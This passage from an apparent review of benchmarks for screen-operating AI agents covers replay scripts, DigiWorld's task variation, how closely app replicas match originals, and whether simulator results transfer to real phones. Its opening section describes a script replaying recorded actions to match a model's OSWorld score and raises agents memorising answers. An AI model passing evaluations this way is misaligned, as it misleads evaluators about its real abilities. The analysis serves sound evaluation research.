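4. Because nothing in the benchmark changes, the recording works every time. The script's expected success rate on the task is therefore also 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Take a benchmark of three tasks on which the model succeeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and give it five attempts at each:

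| Task | Model's success rate (p) | Chance that all five attempts fail | Script's expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.1⁵ = 0.001% | 99.999% |
| Medium | 50% | 0.5⁵ = 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Hard | 10% | 0.9⁵ = 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Average | 50% | | 79.3% |

A model that succeeds half the time has produced a script that succeeds about 79% of the time. With 20 attempts per task, the script would succeed about 96% of the time. As the number of attempts grows, its success rate approaches 100% on every task that the model can solve at all.

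If k is 1, the formula becomes p, and the script does no better than the model. It also gains nothing on tasks that the model always solves or always fails. On OSWorld, the script led by only half a percentage point, which could come from minor inconsistencies in the benchmark. More importantly, the script did as well as the model there without seeing anything.

Pass@k is a common metric for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all tasks, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The metric makes sense for writing code, where someone can generate five programs, test them all and keep one that works. It makes much less sense for payments, because a correct second attempt doesn't bring back the 50 dollars that the first attempt sent to the wrong Alice.

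The experiment shows that a high score on a fixed benchmark can't distinguish an agent that reads the screen from one that has learned the answers, perhaps from successful attempts in its training data. It doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 memorised OSWorld, since the model had to find a working sequence of actions before anyone could record it. D'Oro and colleagues accept that such benchmarks contain well-designed tasks that test real abilities, and want designers to vary the conditions in which agents attempt them.

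Making an application realistic doesn't stop a script from passing by replaying recorded actions. OSWorld uses real desktop programs, and the script still passed. A perfect replica that always starts from the same data would have the same weakness.

### How DigiWorld changes a task between attempts

DigiWorld has 387 task templates across its 15 apps, and filling in their details gives more than 4,300 specific tasks. A tester can change four things independently:

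| What changes | Example in the payment app |
|---|---|
| Task details | Send 50 dollars to Alice, or 200 dollars to Bob |
| Data | The user has three contacts, or 50 |
| Theme | Light or dark colours, different fonts, tighter or looser spacing |
| Starting screen | The app opens on its home page, or on the settings page |

Each app has about ten sets of data, ten themes and ten starting screens. Combined with the specific tasks, these give more than 3.2 million valid configurations, or over 8,000 for each template. Testers run a random sample of these, and D'Oro and colleagues estimate that 7,740 attempts per model take a few hours on machines running in parallel.

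A recording that taps the second contact, types 50 and confirms will pay the wrong person once the contact list changes. If the app opens on the settings page, the first tap may miss the contact list. The replay script's few successes on DigiWorld came from simple tasks such as logging out, where the button was always in the same place. Different colours alone would hardly have affected the script, because its actions don't depend on them. Most of the protection against replay must therefore come from changes to the task details, the data, the starting screen and the position of the controls.

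Combining the four factors at random would produce many tasks that are impossible or already complete. D'Oro and colleagues run three kinds of check before they test any agent:

- **The data have to agree with each other.** When a task needs an extra record, the designers leave placeholders in it, and a program fills them in from the chosen set of data. One placeholder in the payment app produces an amount that is always lower than the user's balance. Another gives a new transaction a date in the middle of the existing history, so that the agent can't always find it at the top.
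- **The task has to be possible.** A program checks conditions such as whether the contact exists, whether the balance covers the payment, and whether a list with a maximum length has room for another item. It also works out some conditions for itself. For example, if a record refers to the first room in a smart home, the home has to have a room.
- **The task can't already be done.** The program that will judge the agent first runs on the starting data. If it reports success before the agent has done anything, the designers exclude that combination.

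These checks mainly concern data. They would catch an empty wallet, but not a theme that makes the Confirm button almost invisible. They also rely on the judging program, so a fault in that program could make a bad configuration look valid. As noted in the write-up of D'Oro's 2026 talk on the work, a benchmark that prevents replay may still be gamed in other ways.

### Whether the average shifts measure sensitivity or chance

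Because DigiWorld's factors are independent, a tester can change one and keep the other three fixed. D'Oro and colleagues compared pairs of configurations that differed in only one factor and calculated how far apart the success rates were, ignoring the direction of the change. For Claude, the average differences were as follows:

| Factor changed | Average shift in success rate |
|---|---|
| Task details | 18.6 points |
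| Data | 17.1 points |
| Theme | 16.1 points |
| Starting screen | 14.4 points |

D'Oro and colleagues found that Claude's success rate changed by 16 percentage points with a dark theme, but some or all of that difference may be due to chance. They didn't subtract the variation between an agent's repeated attempts at the same task, which can be large.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time regardless of theme. If it makes three attempts in light mode and three in dark mode, it might succeed twice in one and once in the other, an apparent shift of 33 points. Over many such comparisons, the average shift would be about 31 points. With 20 attempts in each mode, it would still be about 13 points. Positive and negative differences don't cancel out because the calculation ignores their direction.

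The paper reports 20 attempts per configuration in its main description but three in the appendix that calibrates its statistics. Most of DigiWorld's configurations are either very easy or very hard for current models, which makes chance differences smaller than in the example. Even so, D'Oro and colleagues conclude that chance explains most of the variation. The success rates of different configurations of the same task had a standard deviation of about 19 points, which fell to about 5 after they corrected for chance at three attempts.

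The average shifts for the four factors are also close together, as one would expect if much of each figure is the same random variation. The size of the shift depends more on the app than on the factor. Every factor produced an average shift of at least 24 points in the video app, while none produced more than about 11 in QwikShop, one of the shopping apps.

DigiWorld is good evidence that variation defeats replay, because the fall from 45.7% to 6.9% is far too large to be chance. It is weak evidence that strong agents are sensitive to themes, since the 16-point figure for themes could mostly be chance.

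### Whether themes are the right thing to vary

The strongest reason to doubt this approach is that agents may not meet these variations in real use. By the formula for S, a test version is useful only if it resembles versions that people often use, and hardly anyone reads a calendar in an ornate script font. Ten themes of one payment app also have the same menus, steps and controls, so they are still only one app.

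*Affora* (Gao, 2026) compared these two kinds of difference. In one experiment, agents used five interface components, such as menus and forms, in sixteen visual themes. Agents that read the page's underlying structure completed 99.5% of tasks, the same as with plain controls. Agents that worked from an image of the page completed 92%, compared with 94% with plain controls.

In another experiment, Gao built the same sixty components in nine ways, once in plain HTML and once with each of eight component libraries, which are sets of ready-made buttons, menus and other controls. On the same tasks, a mid-range model succeeded in 91% of attempts with plain HTML, but in 68% to 87% with the libraries. It had trouble when choices appeared only after a click, or when the page didn't make clear what state a control was in. When Gao repaired one set of faulty components in two stages, the success rate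 rose from 43% to 67% after the first stage and to 90% after the second.

How developers built the controls mattered far more than which colours they used. Material UI, the library that all 11 of REAL's replicas use, had the lowest score. A benchmark that uses only one library can't show whether an agent's failures come from the task or from the library.

Gao warns against applying some of the visual results to agents that must locate controls from the raw image alone. The library result is about what the page's code reveals to an agent, so the effect may be smaller for agents that use only screenshots.

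Real apps differ in many ways that changing the colour scheme can't reproduce. The less common apps in MobileBench-OL, on which the best agent did much worse, came from many different teams, which designed different menus and put things in different places.

Varying the data is easier to defend than varying the interface. Users have different contacts, messages and balances, and a benchmark designer doesn't need to guess which interface designs will be popular. Varying the data also protects against agents replaying a memorized sequence of actions.

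### Adding variation to more faithful applications

Designers can combine realism and variation. D'Oro and colleagues include both in their five principles, and most of what DigiWorld varies could also vary in a replica. For example, a tester can load different contacts into a copy of WeChat without changing its appearance.

*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) varies the content of the apps on MobileGym's simulated phone while keeping the apps themselves the same. Its system, PAIR, takes a description of a user, finds the posts, products and other items that best match that person's interests, and puts them in the apps. A gardener and a football fan see different feeds in the same app, but the agent gets the same request for both.

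The six agents completed between 47.5% and 53.7% of tasks. The largest difference between an agent's best and worst user was 9.31 percentage points, which may be partly chance because it compares the two most extreme users. Only 16.7% to 25.8% of tasks succeeded for every user. Chance would make this figure low even if the content made no difference, because an agent that succeeds half the time on a task will often fail for at least one user.

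Park and colleagues also compared individual steps. Agents did 7 to 15 points worse on screens with user-specific content than on screens that look the same for everyone. They often selected the wrong item. This comparison is more informative, but a screen full of posts may be harder than a settings menu for any user.

Variation in how an application behaves has produced larger effects. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, created BreakingWeb, which has 519 tasks on seven websites that the tester hosts. An agent attempts each task once on the normal site and once after a change. The request and the conditions for success stay the same, and a competent user can work around every change. The changes affect four parts of the site:

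- its content, for example by adding a phishing email or a record that resembles the right one;
- the data on its server, for example by scrambling the times of messages;
- its network responses, for example by returning a temporary error;
- the page in the browser, for example by ignoring a click.

The changes lowered the success rates of six agents by 22.9 percentage points on average. Unlike DigiWorld's average shifts, this figure counts gains against losses, so lucky and unlucky attempts largely cancel out. People who tried 140 of the tasks also did worse, by 10.0 points on their first attempt and 5.7 points when they repeated the task. Some of the agents' drop therefore occurred because the changes made tasks harder for anyone.

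Many of the failures came from one kind of change, in which the site reported that it had saved the agent's work when it hadn't. Agents failed 70% of these attempts, usually because they didn't check that the work had been saved. Changing the site's colour scheme would not test for this mistake.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of everyday disturbances, adding 42 kinds, including pop-ups, delays, incoming calls and confusing labels, to 207 web and phone tasks. For the seven agents tested, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its original value. But agents had at most ten steps per attempt, so closing a pop-up used a tenth of them. With more steps, some agents would probably have recovered.

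Neither experiment shows how often agents will fail in ordinary use. Yin and colleagues based each change on a type of failure that occurs on real websites, but they put a failure into every altered task. Real sites rarely report a save that didn't happen. To estimate S, a tester would need to know how common each problem is, and only the companies that run the sites are likely to have good figures.

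Designers can add data or faults to an existing app more easily than they can make it work like a different product, but they can now build more apps instead. At the pace AppSim-Bench's designers copied Uber Eats, they could build ten food delivery apps in about 24 hours, each copying a different real design. Google's Mirror Dimension seems to apply this idea with thousands of believable sites, a scale few others could afford.

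Every additional app also needs its own checks. D'Oro and colleagues wrote separate rules for filling in the data of each DigiWorld app, since a safe amount in a payment app has no equivalent in a music player. A tester who generates ten apps but skips this work will count impossible tasks as agent failures.

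## How close the imitations come to the originals

The comparisons published so far suggest that copies of real products match the originals' appearance more often than their behavior. These comparisons measure similarity in very different ways, so a copy that scores 65% in one paper can be closer to its original than one that scores 90% in another.

### Whether people can tell a copy from the real app

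Feng and colleagues used a blind comparison to test how realistic AppSim-Bench's apps look. Seven annotators saw matching material from a real app and its copy, and either picked the real one or answered "undecided". Each pair consisted of either single screenshots or sequences of screens from continuous use.

| | Single screenshots | Screen sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 510 | 255 |
| Undecided | 46.3% | 35.7% |
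| Judgments in which the annotator picked one | 274 | 164 |
| Share of those that took the copy for the real app | 19.0% | 15.2% |

To get a single figure for each column, one can treat every undecided answer as a coin flip:

share correct = (correct picks + half of the undecided answers) / all judgments

For screenshots, this gives (222 + 118) / 510, or about 67%. For sequences, it gives (139 + 45.5) / 255, or about 72%. Perfect copies would score 50% and obvious fakes 100%, so the copies are good but distinguishable from the originals. Annotators who gave a definite answer were right more than 80% of the time.

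Imitations seem easier to spot in motion than in a still picture, probably because a sequence also shows how one screen leads to the next. The difference is under six percentage points and comes from only seven people, so it's modest evidence.

People may not be the right judges of a test for agents. Someone might recognise a copied shop by an odd product photo, but the photo doesn't change which button an agent should press. Agents can also fail because of details that people barely notice. In OpenApps, for example, a dark theme ruined UI-TARS's results at one screen resolution. Some agents also read a page's underlying code, which can differ between two pages that look identical. Gao's experiments with component libraries showed that such differences can matter a lot, but comparing screenshots would not reveal them.

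A more direct test would show an agent the same screen in both versions and compare the actions it chooses. But human judgments don't depend on one agent and won't go out of date when a new model appears.

### Similarity scores and ratings

Software can also measure how alike two screens look. Kim, Son and Oh (2026), in *IGG*, a benchmark of whether agents can find and click hidden controls, did this for 16 imitations of products such as Gmail, Figma and Netflix. A vision model turns each screenshot into a long list of numbers, and a formula compares the two lists:

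cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the lists for the two screenshots, and a result of 1 means that they point in the same direction. With the vision model DINO, copies had an average similarity of 0.77 to their own originals and 0.54 to the other 15 originals. Copies were also more similar to their own originals with two other vision models.

This is a weak test, since it shows only that the imitation of Gmail looks more like Gmail than like Spotify. A stricter test would compare the imitation's score with the similarity between two real Gmail accounts, or between this year's Gmail and last year's.

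Similarity scores can also miss small differences that matter. *Code2World* (2026), which describes a model that predicts the next screen of an interface, warns that general image-similarity measures focus on pixel-level texture and don't capture whether an interface follows its own rules. A greyed-out Confirm button may differ from an active one by only a few pixels, but an agent can use only the active one.

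How an app responds is harder to judge from pictures, so Kim and colleagues also asked 15 people to compare seven of the copies with the real products. On five-point scales, the copies averaged 4.50 for look, 4.64 for response and 4.75 for whether tasks could be carried out. The Google Maps copy scored lowest for response, at 4.07. The ratings are high, but people can rate only the controls they try, and a brief comparison is unlikely to reveal rules that fail only in unusual cases.

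### What AppSim-Bench's missing pages do to its scores

The simplest way to measure how much of an app's function a copy reproduces is to count what is missing. Feng and colleagues diagrammed one real app's pages and the routes between them, and marked which ones their copy kept. They don't give counts, so the diagram doesn't show what share of the app they reproduced.

Feng and colleagues checked how much the "page under development" notices might raise scores, since a notice can alert an agent to a wrong turn. They replayed 654 runs by three agents on six of the apps and found 28 in which the agent reached a notice and still succeeded.

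| Agent | Runs | Reached a notice and succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 218 | 8 (3.7%) |
| GPT-5 | 218 | 16 (7.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 218 | 4 (1.8%) |
| Total | 654 | 28 (4.3%) |

Seven of GPT-5's 16 cases came from its 34 runs on the copy of Uber Eats. The notices could therefore account for up to 21 percentage points of GPT-5's success rate on that app.

Feng and colleagues say in their main text that missing pages account for at most 4.28% of "measured success", but their appendix gets this figure by dividing the 28 cases by all 654 runs, including the failures. As a share of successful runs, the figure would be considerably higher. If the three agents did as well on these six apps as on the whole benchmark, they succeeded about 220 times, and about 13% of those successes involved a notice.

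Feng and colleagues call their figure a pessimistic upper bound because it assumes that the agent would have failed in all 28 runs without the notice. That description is fair for inflated scores, but the audit counts only successes, so it can't detect missing pages that make an agent fail. If an agent tries to repeat an earlier meal order from a page that exists in the real Uber Eats but not in the copy, and then gives up or runs out of steps, the benchmark records an ordinary failure. To catch such cases, someone would also have to examine the failed runs that reached a notice and check whether the same route works in the real app.

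Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the apps' behaviour only indirectly, without calculating what share of the interactive elements they had implemented.

### Weighting pages by how often people visit them

Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *PhoneWorld*, come closer to a direct measurement. They built 34 Android apps modelled on consumer products and compared four of them with 963 recordings of the real apps in use: Douban, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Meituan Waimai. The recordings contain 6,442 page visits, which the researchers sorted into 94 types of page. They graded the copy of each type from 0 to 3:

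- **0:** the page is absent.
- **1:** something appears on the screen, but a user can't reach a page that does the same job.
- **2:** a user can reach the page and do something useful there, but important content or actions are missing.
- **3:** the page's main action works and has the expected effect on the app's data.

Coverage at grade k is then

C(k) = visits to page types graded k or higher / all visits

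Suppose 100 recorded visits to a payment app include 60 to the home page, 30 to the transfer page and 10 to a page for disputing charges. If the copy's home page has grade 3, its transfer page grade 2 and its dispute page grade 0, coverage is 90% at grades 1 and 2 but 60% at grade 3. A missing page therefore lowers coverage more the more often people visit it.

| What Liu and colleagues measured | Four apps together | Lowest-scoring app |
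|---|---|---|
| Page appears (grade 1 or higher) | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| Page is reachable and useful (grade 2 or higher) | 92.4% | 82.9% |
| Main action works (grade 3) | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| Direct moves between pages, if recorded at least twice | 59.7% | 40.1% |
| Direct moves between pages, if recorded at least ten times | 73.7% | 54.1% |
| Look | 65.0% | 60.3% |

The copies include nearly every page that people visit in the real apps, but about a quarter of visits are to pages whose main action doesn't fully work in the copies. The copies also lack many of the direct routes between pages, so an agent may have to take a longer route than it would in the real app.

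The appearance score covers only pages that exist in both versions. It gives each page up to two points for each of five aspects, such as layout and key elements, where one point means a partial match with noticeable differences. The average of 65% is about 1.3 points out of two per aspect. It is unclear whether AppSim-Bench's apps look closer to the originals, because its blind test results can't be converted to this points scale.

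Counting recorded moves also doesn't catch errors where the copy has a shortcut that the original lacks, so the table won't show them.

### What happened when agents rebuilt 250 applications

*RecreationWorld* (2026), from Alibaba, is the largest test of response and function together. It covers 50 applications or websites on each of five platforms: Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. An AI agent could operate the original and had up to 20 hours to build a copy. It couldn't see the original's source code, except on the web, where every browser receives the page's code.

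The researchers scored each copy with hidden tests based on the original's behaviour:

1. AI agents explored the original, listed its features and wrote tests. Each test had fixed starting data, a series of actions and the expected results.
2. The researchers ran every test on the original and discarded those that failed or gave unstable results. People reviewed the rest.
3. They then ran the same tests on the copy. A test that crashed or couldn't reach the right screen counted as a failure, and a copy that didn't start scored zero.

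In one test of Logbert, a Windows program for reading log files, a script loads a fixed file and opens the statistics page. A program reads the values there and compares them with the correct ones, while a model judge looks at the chart. The overall score gives the two kinds of check equal weight:

F = (P + V) / 2

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 58.1%, averaging 58.2% on the programmatic checks and 57.9% on the visual checks. Claude Opus 5 scored 44.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.1%. GPT-6 Astra's copies passed every programmatic check for only seven of the 250 applications (2.8%).

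Not all researchers weight appearance and function equally. *InterWebCoder* (2026) describes IWR-Bench, a test of rebuilding web pages that gives function a weight of 0.7 and appearance a weight of 0.3. In *RecreationWorld*, one Android copy of the app Plus Plus Battery scored 100% on the visual checks and 55.1% on the programmatic ones. Equal weighting gives an overall score of 78%, while IWR-Bench's weights would give 69%. The separate scores are more useful than either average because they show that the app looked finished but failed nearly half of the programmatic checks.

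A program can behave like another without sharing its code, and only the behaviour matters to someone who operates it through the screen, so comparing source code would not be a good substitute for these tests. The researchers did compare the code, but to see whether the agents had memorised the originals. On the four platforms other than the web, the median copy contained less than 0.1% of the original's lines. The median copy also had only 17% as much code as the original.

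### Why behaviour is harder to copy than structure

The agents reproduced an interface's contents more reliably than its behavior. The researchers compared pass rates by type of test for four models on the four non-web platforms. Tests of static structure had the highest pass rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and platform. The lowest pass rate was always for buttons, interactions or computed results, and it was 9 to 34 percentage points below the rate for structure. On websites, the pass rate for interactions was 28 to 37 points below the rate for static content.

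A likely reason is that a single screenshot shows most of a page's structure, while finding a rule requires trying several inputs. Many formulas could produce the same calorie figure on a step counter, so someone has to change the number of steps and the user's weight to find the right one. When copying an Android pedometer, GPT-6 Astra entered 0, 1, 1,000, 1,234 and 10,000 steps, changed the weight and gender, and corrected the calculation and rounding. The finished copy passed all 85 programmatic tests.

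The four models that the researchers studied most closely entered two different values in the same field of the original in only 13% to 17% of their runs. The agents also left many late errors undiscovered, because they restarted the copy and looked at it after their last change in only 24% to 48% of runs. The researchers don't claim that these habits caused the gap, which would take a separate experiment to show.

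Some rules also depend on what the user did earlier. In a copy of PhotoCollage, a program for arranging pictures, Undo restored the photos' arrangement but left a rotated photo rotated. The opening screen looked correct, and only someone who rotated a photo and then chose Undo would have found the fault.

The scores are a poor guide to how closely the replicas in existing benchmarks match their originals. The agents in *RecreationWorld* worked without human help, and the tests covered whole applications. In AppSim-Bench, people corrected every app, and the apps needed to support only a known set of tasks, so they probably do much better on those tasks. On the other hand, the originals in *RecreationWorld* were mostly open-source programs that needed no login or outside service. A commercial app that relies on a large company's servers would be harder to copy in full.

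PhoneWorld's results show the same pattern, even though people did the final testing of its copies. The copies had nearly all the pages but reproduced the actions on them less well.

### The right result by the wrong route

A state check at the end of a task can miss errors in how the copy responds along the way. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such error in a copy of Meituan, a Chinese app for deliveries and local services. In the real app, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation request before anything changes, but the copy turned the setting off at once. A program that checks only the final setting would accept both versions.

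A copy that leaves out the real app's confirmation step can make a benchmark task easier or harder. An agent that taps once and stops would pass on the copy but fail on the real app. An agent that taps the button by mistake can cancel on the real app but not on the copy.

Wang and colleagues therefore checked the whole route. They took 200 recordings of people completing tasks in ten real apps and repeated each task on a copy. An AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the attempt with the recording and asked six questions:

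- Could the attempt reach the end of the task?
- Did the pages present the required information and controls?
- Did the app start in the right state and keep track of it?
- Did each action have the right effect?
- Was the final result right?
- Were the items, their values and the links between them right?

The copy passed a task only if all six answers were yes. People checked 1,200 of these comparisons and agreed with the reviewer's overall verdict in about 90% of them.

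| How the copies were built | Reached the end | Passed all six checks |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent working from the recordings | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| A method modelled on PhoneWorld | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| A method modelled on GUI-Genesis | 94.8% | 59.8% |
| Trace2World | 98.0% | 91.1% |
| Trace2World, using tests it generated itself | 98.5% | 79.1% |

Checking only whether a task can be finished can be misleading, as the third row shows. The task could be finished in almost all copies modelled on GUI-Genesis, which builds one small app per task, but only three in five reproduced the whole task correctly.

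Trace2World does better partly because it combines all the recordings of an app into one description before anyone writes code. If two recordings conflict and nothing on the screen explains why, it leaves that behaviour out. It then repeats the recorded tasks on the copy and repairs any differences from the recordings. When Wang and colleagues replaced this comparison with tests the system generated from its own understanding of the app (last row), the copies still reached the end but passed all six checks 12 percentage points less often. As with GUI-Genesis, a system's own tests can repeat its misunderstandings.

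The comparison between methods is less certain. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the rival methods from published descriptions, and in the PhoneWorld version an AI reviewer replaced the human testers. The 22.4% is therefore not a score for PhoneWorld's own apps.

Trace2World's 91.1% also measures only how well the copies reproduce known routes, because Wang and colleagues had built the copies from the same recordings, and every recording shows a person succeeding. It doesn't measure what happens when an agent takes a wrong turn. If an agent taps something outside the supported routes, nothing changes and it gets a message that the item is not interactive. A real app doesn't give such feedback, which could help an agent in much the same way as AppSim-Bench's notices.

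### Copies that people approve without a score

Several projects rely on reviewers' approval. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes 153 rebuilt websites; reviewers checked how they looked, how they functioned and whether their tasks were valid until they approved each site. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), reviewers compared copies of websites with recordings of people using the originals, typically for three to five rounds, until the visible behaviour matched. Chae and colleagues say their recreated websites preserve the functional structure needed for training but are not identical to the originals.

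In *OpenMobile-2*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add 35 commercial-style apps to MobileGym. The median app has 37 page addresses, 166 interactive actions and 86 moves between pages. Without the same counts for the real apps, these figures don't show how much of each original was reproduced. People compared each copy with the live app and had it refined until the two matched closely, but Yan and colleagues don't report a score for how closely they matched.

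MobileGym has a similar gap. To show that their simulator is close enough, Wu and colleagues rely mainly on how a trained agent performs on a real phone, not on a direct comparison of the simulated and real versions.

Human review surely improves these copies; it led to corrections in AppSim-Bench's Uber Eats app, for example. But approval depends on what the reviewers happened to try, and outsiders can't use it to compare one benchmark's copies with another's. Designers who already have recordings of the real app could practically add grades like PhoneWorld's. PhoneWorld's four apps had 94 types of page in total, so a reviewer would have to grade about two dozen per app.

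## Whether results on imitations hold on real software

The direct way to find out whether results on a copied application hold on the real one is to run the same agents on both. Measuring how closely the copy matches the original tests this indirectly. Only a few groups have published comparisons of agents on both, mostly with phone apps, and they tested different things.

### Three claims about transfer

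Call an agent's success rate in the imitation s and its success rate on the real software r. A researcher who says that results transfer could mean any of three things:

1. Success rates match: r is close to s for each agent.
2. Rankings match: if agent A has a higher s than agent B, it also has a higher r.
3. Training gains match: if training raises s by some amount, it raises r by about the same amount.

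If agents' scores in a copy closely match their scores in the real app, rankings and training gains mostly carry over too, but they can also carry over when the scores don't match. Suppose agent A completes 80% of tasks in a copy and 50% in the real app, while agent B completes 60% and 30%. A ranks above B in both, and if A is a trained version of B, the 20-point gain also appears in both, although each agent's score is 30 points too high in the copy. Someone could rely on the copy to choose between A and B, but not to decide whether to let A pay bills unsupervised.

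MobileGym, GUI-Genesis, ScaleWoB and WebForge have produced evidence on these claims. So has the system introduced in *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which generates invented apps for training agents to navigate between screens.

| System | What the researchers compared | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| MobileGym | One model before and after training, on matching tasks in the simulator and on a phone | Success rates, training gains |
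| GUI-Genesis | Four versions of one model, on the same 149 requests in generated and real apps | All three |
| ScaleWoB | Five agents, on 120 generated tasks and 20 similar real ones | Rankings |
| WebForge | Leading models, on WebForge and on someone else's benchmark | Rankings, weakly |
| GUI Exploration Lab | Models trained in invented apps, on real screens and real apps | Training gains |

### MobileGym's test on a real phone

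Wu and colleagues tested a small model on a Redmi Note 12 Turbo with real apps, before and after training it in MobileGym. They checked every phone result by hand.

| | Simulator | Phone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9% | 32.2% | 1.7 points |
| After training | 76.7% | 72.9% | 3.8 points |
| Gain | 42.8 points | 40.7 points | 2.1 points |

The share of the gain that carried over is

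40.7 / 42.8 = 95.1%

The figures cover 59 tasks. Each version of the model attempted each task once on the phone, and successes rose from 19 to 43. The simulator figures are averages over four attempts.

On tasks that change something in an app, the trained model's successful attempts also took a similar number of steps in both places, averaging 12.2 on the phone and 10.1 in the simulator. The typical difference within a single pair of attempts was larger, at over five steps.

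In one example, the trained model handled a situation it had not met in training. The task was to post in a Reddit community that required a label on every post, and the Post button stayed grey until the user picked one. The untrained model tapped the grey button until it ran out of steps. The trained model tapped it twice, identified the label as required from its asterisk, chose one and posted after 22 steps in all.

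### How precise a score on 59 tasks is

The trained model's 72.9% would probably have been a little different with another 59 tasks, or on another day. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 43 successes in 59 attempts:

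1. p = 43/59 = 0.729, and z² = 3.84.
2. z²/2n = 0.033, and 1 + z²/n = 1.065.
3. The square root is √(0.00335 + 0.00028) = 0.060, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.118.
4. The interval is (0.729 + 0.033 ± 0.118) / 1.065, or about 60% to 83%.

A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. Wu and colleagues also ran 15 tasks that both versions of the model had almost always failed in the simulator, and both failed all 15 on the phone. The simpler formula gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any chance of success, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 20%.

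For the untrained model's 19 successes, the interval is 22% to 45%. This doesn't overlap with the trained model's interval, so training almost certainly helped on the phone. The 95.1% figure is much less certain, because combining the two intervals gives a gain of roughly 23 to 55 points, or anywhere from about half the simulated gain to more than all of it. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, since both versions of the model attempted the same tasks.

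### How the choice of tasks affects the comparison

These intervals are calculated as if the 59 tasks were a random sample, but the tasks were not chosen at random. Wu and colleagues first ran both versions of the model four times on all 256 test tasks in the simulator, then sorted the tasks by the results.

| Group | Passes in four simulated attempts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | Untrained at most 1, trained at least 3 | 26 |
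| Already reliable | Both at least 3 | 21 |
| Mixed | Any other combination | 20 |
| Got worse | Untrained at least 3, trained at most 1 | 0 |
| Failed by both | Both at most 1 | 189 |

They took all 67 tasks from the first three groups and dropped eight that they could not run on the phone in an equivalent form. Three would have permanently changed an account, one would have used up something they couldn't restore, and four needed starting data, such as an invented meeting history, that they couldn't set up on a real phone. The 15 tasks that both versions failed were a random sample from the last group.

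The selection of tasks makes the trained model look far more capable than it is. It completed 72.9% of the chosen tasks on the phone but only 22.2% of all 256 tasks in the simulator. Weighting the phone results by the size of each group gives a better estimate for the full set, about 8% before training and 19% after, compared with 9.4% and 22.2% in the simulator. Training therefore probably added about 11 points on the phone across the full set, not 41. This estimate assumes that results on the eight dropped tasks would have been similar to those on the other 59.

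Choosing tasks by their simulator results also exaggerates the simulated gain. If the trained model succeeds at a task half the time, both in the simulator and on the phone, it will pass at least three of four simulated attempts 31% of the time by luck. On the tasks where that happens, it will average 80% in the simulator but still 50% on the phone, so a perfect simulator would seem to overstate the success rate by 30 points. The same luck makes the untrained model look worse in the simulator than it is. A fresh set of simulated attempts would probably have shown a gain of less than 42.8 points, so the true share that carried over to the phone may be higher than 95.1%.

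MobileGym's answer form, which the phone test didn't use, has a similar effect. On the twelve improved tasks that involve the form, the untrained model passed 2.1% of attempts in the simulator and 25.0% on the phone, while the trained model passed 79.2% and 83.3%. Training therefore added 77 points in the simulator and 58 on the phone. Some of this difference comes from selecting tasks that had improved, but some is probably because training taught the model to fill in a form that real phones don't have.

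The hand checks also changed the results. Wu and colleagues first had a model judge grade the phone attempts. If they had left its mistakes in, the count of successes would have risen from about 22 to 44, and about 87% of the gain would have appeared to carry over.

Wu and colleagues call their experiment an "existence proof" that training in MobileGym can produce behaviour that works on a real phone, not a comprehensive study of transfer. That is fair, because they tested one small model, with one training run, on one phone. The gain on the phone is too large for any of these objections to explain. But both versions come from the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether MobileGym would rank different developers' agents correctly.

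### GUI-Genesis, where about half the gain carried over

Cao and colleagues took 149 requests for real WeChat mini-apps, none used in training, and generated an imitation for each. They ran four versions of Qwen-2.5-VL-32B in both the imitations and the real apps. People judged the attempts in the real apps, and programs checked those in the imitations.

| Version of the model | Generated apps | Real apps | Difference |
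|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.9% | 36.9% | 2.0 points |
| Trained on real apps | 44.3% | 40.9% | 3.4 points |
| Trained in generated apps, with a model judge | 47.7% | 41.6% | 6.0 points |
| Trained in generated apps, with program checks | 49.0% | 42.3% | 6.7 points |

On real apps, the version trained in generated apps with program checks had 63 successes out of 149, and the version trained on real apps had 61. The Wilson interval for the first score is 35% to 50%, so the two versions effectively tied. Cao and colleagues emphasise the first version's lead and suggest that delays, unstable apps and a mistaken judge made training on real apps less effective. They may be right, but the lead is too small to show it.

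A tie is still a good result for the generated apps because they are much cheaper to train on. Cao and colleagues estimate that one pass through 1,000 training tasks costs more than $28,000 on real apps, mostly for rented phones, and almost nothing on the generated ones.

Training in generated apps with program checks added 15 successes in the generated apps and eight in the real ones, so about 53% of the gain carried over, a smaller share than in MobileGym's phone test. Both versions trained in generated apps also have larger differences between their generated-app and real-app scores than the others do. They may have learned some habits that help only in generated apps, although different results on a few tasks would have changed the pattern.

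Differences between the two experiments could explain why the shares are 95% and 53%. Wu and colleagues mostly tested tasks on which simulated training had helped, while Cao and colleagues tested all 149. The simulations differ too, since MobileGym simulates a whole phone while GUI-Genesis builds a small app for each task. With numbers this small, chance could also account for much of the difference.

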